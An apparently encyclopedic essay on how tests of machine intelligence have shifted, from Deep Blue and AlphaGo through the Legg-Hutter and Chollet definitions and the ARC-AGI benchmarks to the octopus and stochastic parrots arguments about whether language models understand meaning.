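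Searle's argument rules out every program, so no improvement to a program could answer it. Block ruled out only programs whose processing is too simple. He expected that an intelligent machine, if anyone built one, would have general methods for learning and solving problems, which an engineer can check for.

### Chess as a test, and Tesler's saying

Chess seemed a good place to look for such methods. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), the computer scientist recalled it as the game "where one thought man's intellect was put to the real test". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had predicted in 1950 that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to restrict their concept of thinking further.

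In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and formal systems, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat every human player. He thought a program might one day do so, but that it would need general intelligence and would be as temperamental as a person. It might refuse a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

The same book popularised a saying of the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In his *CV*, Tesler dated the saying to about 1970 and gave the original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

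The two wordings make different claims. The popular one is about the name of a research field, and people had described the field that way without complaint. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, traced a version to 1971, when the British researcher Donald Michie credited his colleague Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. When a field works on unsolved problems, the solved ones move to other fields. Algebra by computer, for example, began as AI and became a branch of algorithm design. In a passage reprinted in The Daily Omnivore's *AI Effect* (2013), McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed the programs that worked and left AI researchers with the failures.

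Tesler's original wording is about people's idea of intelligence, and only a change in that idea could amount to moving the goalposts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was also talking about this idea when he complained that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people say, "Oh, that's just a computation." Weizenbaum had noticed the same reaction to explanations of ELIZA.

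### Deep Blue

When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov answered, "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). Ten months later Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

Deep Blue generated every legal move, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that added up features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move. The scoring drew on the chess knowledge of a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, according to the magazine Distillations, and the machine also had a guide to opening moves.

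Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −5 to the machine, while move B allows two replies, leading to positions worth +1 and 0. The opponent will choose the worse position for the machine each time, so A is worth −5, B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. It can also save work by what programmers call pruning. If it examines B first and then finds the reply to A worth −5, it can ignore all the other replies to A, because A is already worse than B.

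Deep Blue was fast, but Lighthill had been right that speed alone would not defeat the combinatorial explosion. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) puts its speed at 200 million move sequences a second, and *An Architect of A.I* (The Dish, 2013) gives a maximum of 330 million positions. At 200 million a second, three minutes of searching covers 36 billion positions. With 30 legal moves at each turn, that allows a search of every line to a depth of only about seven moves, counting each side's moves separately. Pruning can roughly double the depth in the best case, and Deep Blue followed some forcing lines further.

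Kasparov beat Deep Blue by four points to two in February 1996. In May 1997, in New York, an improved version beat him by 3½ to 2½. People soon cited "brute force" as a reason why this didn't count as intelligence. In an interview quoted in infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018), Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's own programmers, said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". A commentary on the match, on the Washington Examiner's website, insisted that computers do not think: "They simply calculate." Yet its author was alarmed, because grandmasters who watched the second game said they could have taken the machine for a great human player.

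Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, admitted that he had been wrong to tell his students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but only because it was too narrow to recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected the complaint that it searched "blindly", arguing that any real explanation of intelligence will break intelligence down into small steps that are not intelligent themselves, as the operations of a single neuron presumably are not.

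McDermott's example was a grandmaster whose skill consists largely of comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied before. The right one "just occurs" to the player, and people call this insight. If a computer did the same thing, its records would show it laboriously checking 10,000 positions, and people would call it mechanical. This argument defeats any objection that relies only on the steps being simple. It does not address the objection that Deep Blue's steps could do nothing except play chess, which was true.

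Kasparov's impressions show how unreliable it can be to judge intelligence from moves alone. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice in the first game of 1996 as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back, and he wondered whether the same move, made for a different reason, was still intelligent. In the 1997 match he took another move for a sign of human intelligence, but according to Distillations, the program had failed to settle on a best move and a safeguard had made it play one at random.

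The argument about method did not affect the practical results for chess players. Kasparov later wrote that a $50 program for a home computer would crush most grandmasters.

### AlphaGo

Some people pointed to Go as a harder game for computers. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at it. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so looking six moves ahead produces about 244 trillion sequences, compared with 729 million in chess. Programmers had also failed to write a good formula for scoring positions, because the value of a stone depends on the pattern across much of the board.

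AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned which moves deserve attention and how good a position is, both of which Deep Blue's programmers had supplied. Its policy network assigned a probability to each possible move in a position. The developers first trained it to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it reached 57% accuracy. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its parameters to make winning moves more likely. They used such games to train a second network, the value network, to estimate who would win from the position alone.

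During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search, repeating four steps many thousands of times.

1. Starting from the current position, it followed moves that had done well in the search so far, or that the policy network rated highly and the search had rarely tried.
2. When it reached a position that it had not yet explored, it added that position to its tree.
3. It scored the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played to the end.
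4. It used this score to update the average for every move on the path.

AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often. Its developers reported that, in an earlier match against the European champion, it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, was so unusual that professional commentators first suspected a mistake. The move turned out to be strong, and AlphaGo won the game. From what it had learned from human games, AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times, but its search found that the move was good. In the fourth game Lee found a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely. The program misjudged the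 position for several turns afterwards and lost.

Brute force is a poor description of how AlphaGo played. It examined a tiny, well-chosen part of the possibilities, using knowledge that no programmer had written down. Dreyfus had thought that a digital computer could not pick out promising moves the way a human player does, without counting through them, but the policy network did something close to that. The infostory article nevertheless extended the charge to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with the subtitle "It's all About Brute Force". In 1997 the phrase referred to the number of positions a machine examined during a game, but for a trained network it has to refer mainly to the computing used in training.

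Two other objections do apply to AlphaGo. It needed millions of games to reach its strength, far more than Lee could play in a lifetime, so it does poorly if intelligence means learning efficiently. It was also as narrow as Deep Blue. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero weakened the second objection by using the same learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though with a separately trained network for each. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat a conventional program that examined about 60 million.

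### Why chess was a poor proxy

In both matches a person sat opposite the champion to move Deep Blue's pieces or place AlphaGo's stones. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this imbalance between reasoning and physical skills, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old child.

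He explained it by evolution. Natural selection has improved seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, and people now do both without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly and badly. A task can therefore feel hard because human brains are poorly suited to it, even if it needs little computation. Brooks said that researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging".

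This explains why chess was a poor test of machine intelligence. Nearly everyone can recognise a cup, cross a room and follow a conversation, so nobody thinks of testing a chess player for these abilities. Observers who treated a chess program like a strong human player were therefore crediting it with abilities that nobody had checked. They also took for granted the general ability that, Chollet argues, human players must have used to learn the game.

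The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which ones will prove hard for machines. His objection is a good reason not to use the paradox for forecasting. But the case against chess as a test of intelligence depends only on the weaker claim that a task can be hard for people without being equally hard for machines, as Deep Blue showed.

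### Who changed their mind about chess

The three questions applied to the Winograd schemas (who had accepted the old test, how the machine passed it, and what replaced it) have different answers for different people.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess. Davis, who later helped to design the Winograd test, wrote in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's chess prediction even before the 1997 match. He added that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" After the machine won a game in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. His later reaction, quoted by The Dish, was "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He was correcting his use of chess as a proxy for general intelligence, though the remark alone sounds like moving the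 goalposts. He had admitted his mistake, and his reason for dismissing the result was that the program had won without the general intelligence he had expected it to need.

Searle's 1980 argument already excluded every possible chess program, so Deep Blue's victory was not evidence for or against it, and he had nothing to correct. McDermott was wrong about the date, but he based his verdict on breadth, which no chess result could establish.

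An objection to how a machine works is more convincing from someone who specified the method beforehand. Newell, Shaw and Simon designed their chess program in the 1950s to imitate grandmasters, according to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. Anyone who shared that aim could fairly say that Deep Blue had not met it. But Simon's public prediction of 1957 mentioned only the championship, so a machine that wins by calculation fulfils it, even if it wins late.

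Kasparov is the hardest to classify. He saw intelligence in Deep Blue in 1996, but years after his defeat he wrote that it was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is. Wounded pride may have contributed, but he had also learned how the machine chose its moves, which is a legitimate reason to revise a judgement based on the moves alone.

It is easier to suspect bias in the general reaction than to prove it in any one person. A newspaper column from March 1996, reprinted by Science Musings (1996), reported that most commentators were relieved when Kasparov won the first match, and suggested that they feared "that our minds and Deep Blue are more alike than we care to admit". Tesler's explanation of his saying is similar. Neither offers evidence about what particular commentators had believed before the match, and without it we can't tell whether the same people changed their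 standard or different people were speaking.

Some of the tests proposed to replace chess were better than others. Go was a fair one, since Hut named it 19 years before a machine won, people could play it, and the rules decided the winner. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reported that after Deep Blue's victory the logician Selmer Bringsjord proposed creativity instead, particularly in writing fiction. He gave a principled reason, that chess can in theory be reduced to a series of mathematical operations. But fiction has no final score, and unless the judges and the required quality are fixed beforehand, a sceptic can reject any story a machine writes.

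## Attempts to define intelligence so that it can be measured, 2007 to 2026

Bringsjord proposed fiction as the next test after chess but gave no rule for deciding when a machine had passed. Since 2007, several researchers have tried to avoid that problem by writing a definition of intelligence, or a scale for measuring it, that people could apply to machines not yet built. Each researcher had to choose which sense of intelligence to measure, so a system can score near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

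### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their short definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person, interacts with an environment, such as a game. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. The reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out from experience which actions bring rewards. Its universal intelligence is:

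Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon of pi) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ (mu) is one of these environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
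- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments the most weight to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

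Suppose there are only two environments, a switching game and chess. In the switching game, the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. Suppose also that the switching game has a complexity of 5 bits and chess 15, though real descriptions would be much longer. One agent is a simple learner that tries things and repeats what works. It scores 0.8 in the switching game and 0.1 in chess. The other is a chess specialist that scores the full 1 in chess but 0 in the switching game, because it always presses "up".

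- Learner: 0.8 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/32,768 ≈ 0.025
- Specialist: 0 × 1/32 + 1 × 1/32,768 ≈ 0.00003

The learner scores about 800 times as high. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learning program because Deep Blue could do only one thing. McDermott had made the same complaint in 1997, and the formula gives programs a lower score for being that narrow.

The example also shows a weakness, which is that the learner's score comes almost entirely from the easy game. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few below that level almost completely determine an agent's score.

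A bigger practical problem is that nobody can compute K. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, and that a test could approximate it. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none. The defence is fair, but it means that nobody can use the exact formula to settle a dispute about a particular machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a usable test by running agents on a sample of randomly generated environments.

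The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. But ten bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. If the language has chess built in, chess might have a complexity of 5 bits and the switching game 15. The specialist then scores 0.031 and the learner 0.003, which reverses their ranking.

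Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for every strategy a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. Their proof gives a large weight to an environment in which any departure from the chosen strategy leads to zero reward forever. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". Such reference machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple ones to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which machine is the natural one. The formula therefore makes the idea of breadth precise but does not provide a scale that everyone has to accept.

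Legg and Hutter also took a side in the argument about method, writing that they did not care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside". Leike and Hutter showed that a stored table of actions that covers enough of the early rounds can score almost as well as the best possible agent. Block's conversation table, which he thought had the intelligence of a toaster, works in much the same way.

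### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet put efficiency at the centre in 2019, although he meant efficient use of information rather than of brain tissue or computing power. In simplified form, a system's intelligence at a task is:

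skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet then averages this over a range of tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value. Priors are the relevant information built into the system before it starts to learn the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repeating something it has already learned adds nothing. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far a good solution goes beyond both what the system started with and the simplest rule that fits the training examples.

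For example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and that 0.15 has the label "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the test includes the point −0.1 with the label "true". A system that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1, the maximum, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its intelligence score is 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or about 1.7. The second had priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.6, so its score is 0.5. By Chollet's measure, the first is more than three times as intelligent, even though both got the same test result.

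Chollet presented efficient learning as a useful definition of intelligence, not the only correct one. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, separates intelligence from learning and defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. By this definition, a language model with frozen parameters, which can no longer learn, is still intelligent in a subject if it consistently answers correctly.

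This disagreement has practical consequences. A language model trained on much of the internet has had so much experience that it may score badly on Chollet's ratio even if it does a job perfectly. An employer deciding whether to use the model needs to know how skilled it is, but the ratio becomes important when the work keeps changing in ways that nobody trained the model for.

### An ARC puzzle

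Chollet's formula uses the same uncomputable measure of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so he also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A version with a single row, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell, might look like this:

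```
Example 1:   R . . . B   becomes   . . . R B
Example 2:   R . B . .   becomes   . R B . .
Test:        B . . . R   becomes   ?
```

"Move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Move red to the right until it touches blue" fits both but fails on the test, where blue is on the left. "Move red towards blue until they touch" gives the right answer, B R . . . , and most people see it at once.

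The puzzles use no words and no facts learned at school. Chollet assumed only knowledge that psychologists believe is innate or nearly so, such as how to count small numbers and that objects persist and affect each other by contact. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. A test-taker had three attempts at each test grid and had to get every cell right.

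### ARC-AGI versions 1, 2 and 3

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. In 2024 the winning entry reached 53.5% by training a neural network further on each puzzle's examples before answering. That December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5%, using a very large amount of computing power.

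The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required several steps of reasoning, so people needed about 300 seconds for a puzzle instead of 30. The best contest entry that year scored 24%. In results released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, and the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

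ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and has a few keys or a pointer, but gets no instructions. It has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%.

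When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5%, while the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. The two figures measure different things. The 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, so a typical person might not be able to finish them all. The 0.5% comes from a formula that heavily penalises slow solutions and gives more weight to later levels. The models did play very badly, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap between the models and an ordinary person.

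The gap closed within months. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a task. This harness let the model carry notes from turn to turn. With OpenAI's harness, a "provider adapter", the same model scored 99.9%. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a provider adapter, and the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest had scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

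Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the higher figure. Whether that is fair depends on what the adapter contains. The foundation explained in April why it distrusted harnesses built for its games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without help and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. People had supplied part of the solution in the game where it scored 97.1%. If OpenAI's adapter contains no advice about the games and only lets Astra manage its own notes and reasoning as it would in other long tasks, 99.9% is a fair measure of what the model can do under those conditions.

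### A moved goalpost or a repaired test

Each time machines did well on one version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize produced a harder one, which looks like moving the goalposts. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations, and that ARC could measure "general fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. After models had mastered the puzzles, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* described the first two versions as measuring "passive fluid intelligence", though the original claim didn't include the word "passive". The tests are also designed around tasks that machines currently do badly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design principle as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the paper on version 3 calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". A test built this way will produce low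 scores at first, however capable the models are at everything else.

There is also good evidence that the old versions needed repair. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a specialised network with only 7 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a typical language model, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test meant to measure general intelligence. The foundation also found signs that large models had seen ARC material in training. When it verified Gemini 3, a Google model, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code. This shows that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material in training, but not how much its score depended on it.

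Chollet had anticipated much of this. In 2019 he warned that his claims might prove "fully incorrect" if ARC turned out to be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts, and he planned to add new puzzles. He also listed the fixed, one-answer format as a weakness. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the alternative he suggested, an interactive test that would score how much feedback a system needed before it succeeded.

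On this evidence, "repaired test" is the better description. The foundation credits the first two versions with detecting the arrival of reasoning models, so it has acknowledged what machines achieved on them. It also stated in advance that beating version 3 would mean matching human efficiency, on average, in private games new to the system. Astra came within a fraction of a point of that in September, if the adapter counts.

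In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the ARC-AGI result impressive but "not proof of AGI". He disputed a claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that Astra was AGI, and expected the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether he is right, because its games are small, have definite solutions and never change while the player is thinking.

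### Levels of AGI and the ten-domain definition

Other researchers have tried to measure breadth directly. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on two separate scales. One is generality, either narrow or general. The other is performance compared with people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult |
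| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

This lets evaluators praise a system's performance without overstating its range. The team rated Deep Blue as "Virtuoso" but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as general but only "Emerging". Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "Competent" is the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The framework doesn't specify which tasks to include or how many of them a system must do at a given level, so two evaluators could apply it honestly and still disagree about a system that is much better at some tasks than others.

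In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors proposed a more detailed standard. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each of ten domains is worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

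GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities matter more than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, up from 0 for GPT-4. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories because they did not retain what they learned from one conversation to the next. By this standard, a chatbot that forgets yesterday's instructions has a real gap in its abilities, but that gap reveals little about how well it does mathematics.

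Giving every domain the same weight is a convention. A system with no lasting memory could score 90%, and it is hard to say whether such a system would be nine-tenths of the way to a human mind. The ten domains also come from studies of how abilities vary among people, and abilities may combine differently in machines.

### Intelligence or achievement

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, the general factor or *g*. In a study published in 2024, the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Larger models tended to have a higher general factor, though the benefit of extra size diminished as models grew.

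Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflected intelligence or mainly achievement. Psychologists define intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and achievement as what someone has learned through instruction and practice. Suppose a researcher tested pupils, some with two years of schooling and others with twelve. Their scores in history, spelling and arithmetic would rise together, even if every pupil were equally good at learning. Some language models have likewise had far more training than others.

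Correlations between scores alone cannot answer this question. Researchers would also have to compare models with similar training, or give them problems unlike anything in their training data and record how quickly they improve. The denominator in Chollet's formula serves the same purpose. For a user who only needs correct answers, achievement may be enough.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

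The choice of definition has had financial consequences. Scientific American reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to help it build AGI. Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to OpenAI's most valuable systems if the board had declared AGI early. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Because this definition depends on profit, a narrow product could meet it by selling widely enough, even if a far more intelligent system that nobody paid for did not.

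The revision of 28 October 2025 gave the final decision to the independent expert panel. It also granted Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration of AGI would no longer immediately end its access. Some of Microsoft's other privileges still depended on the panel's decision.

The panel could use the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, but puzzle scores are weak evidence that a system meets it. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of Astra highlighted the 99.9% score but included no result on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional work. A model might learn new games as fast as a person and still be unreliable at accounting, or the reverse.

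Forecasts of AGI depend on wording too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second date is later because full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work. Someone who quotes 2116 as the arrival of AGI will therefore sound much more sceptical than someone who quotes 2047. Sarma and colleagues add that experts still disagree when they use the same definition, so wording explains only part of the dispute.

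### AGI as an essentially contested term

Aguilera Briones argues that better evidence will not end the argument about what AGI means. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. People who use these words competently keep disagreeing about them because calling something a democracy or a work of art is partly a way of praising it. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise, and rival groups value different things in it. Aguilera Briones writes that the DeepMind levels, the ten domains and Chollet's efficiency are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity.

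He tested this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under a definition based purely on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind levels, the ten domains and Chollet's definition, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, and the systems of late 2026 might do better, so the disagreement between the definitions matters more than any single result. He concludes that governments should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, and who may certify or change it.

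The argument is convincing about the label "intelligent", but it doesn't make every question about AI a matter of values. Once people agree to use ARC-AGI-3 with a particular harness, a system's score is a fact. Critics and enthusiasts can accept the score and still disagree about whether the system deserves to be called intelligent.

Each of these definitions also determines what counts as failure, and a single silly answer is not enough under any of them. An agent fails Legg and Hutter's standard if it earns little reward across many environments, especially simple ones, so losing at chess hardly matters. A system fails Chollet's if it needs far more examples or attempts than a person to learn something new, even if it eventually performs perfectly. It falls short of DeepMind's "Competent" level if the median skilled adult outperforms it across much of the range of cognitive tasks. Under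 the definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors, a serious weakness in any one domain is enough to fail, so a model without lasting memory is not AGI however good its mathematics. Under OpenAI's charter, poor memory or slow learning matters only if it keeps the system from outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

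## Language models and the claim that they only predict words, 2020 to 2026

People can accept a language model's score on a test and still disagree about what the model has learned. On one influential view, training on text teaches a model which words tend to follow which, but not what they mean. Searle had argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. The newer argument is narrower and easier to examine, because it depends on the data a system learned from.

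### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as sounds or marks on a page. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out that intention.

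In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is good at detecting statistical patterns.

1. O listens until it can predict B's replies accurately. It learns which words occur in similar contexts, but it has never seen the things A and B discuss and could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.
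2. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk, which serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent.
3. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. A finds the reply meaningful, but she has supplied the meaning herself.
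4. A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. An answer requires connecting the words to real objects, and O fails.
5. Listening for longer would not have helped, because the messages never included the objects.

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but this is weak evidence against the argument because their training text includes a lot about bears and sticks, whereas O had heard only A and B.

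The fifth step is close to true by definition. If meaning is a link between words and something else, data that contain only words don't contain the link. It is much harder to show that a system trained on such data must fail at any particular task. Bender and Koller argued that to keep sending sensible replies without learning meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O might instead use a compact method that works out new replies from structure in the text, which is also an alternative to Block's conversation table.

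They also limited the argument to systems trained on form alone. They accepted that photographs paired with text could supply some of the missing connection to the world, and that software tests stating what a piece of code should output could do so too, if developers equipped the system to use them. Developers now train most leading models on images as well as text, and reward them for writing code that passes tests. The strict argument therefore doesn't cover these models, though a sceptic can still say that their connection to the world is weak.

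### Stochastic parrots

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the sceptical view its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". This description allows for sentences that nobody has written before, so producing one is not enough to refute it.

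Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy used in training and the stereotypes in internet text. Its warnings about these largely hold whether or not models understand anything. For example, an insult can hurt a reader even if the program that produced it doesn't understand it.

Bender and colleagues wrote that language models generate text without any intention to communicate and without a model of the world or of the reader's mind. Whether a program has intentions depends partly on the definition of intention, but researchers can investigate whether a network contains a model of some part of the world. The sceptics had good evidence about the models of the time. BERT, a Google language model, had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added negated versions of the questions, so that particular words no longer indicated the answers,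 its score fell to chance.

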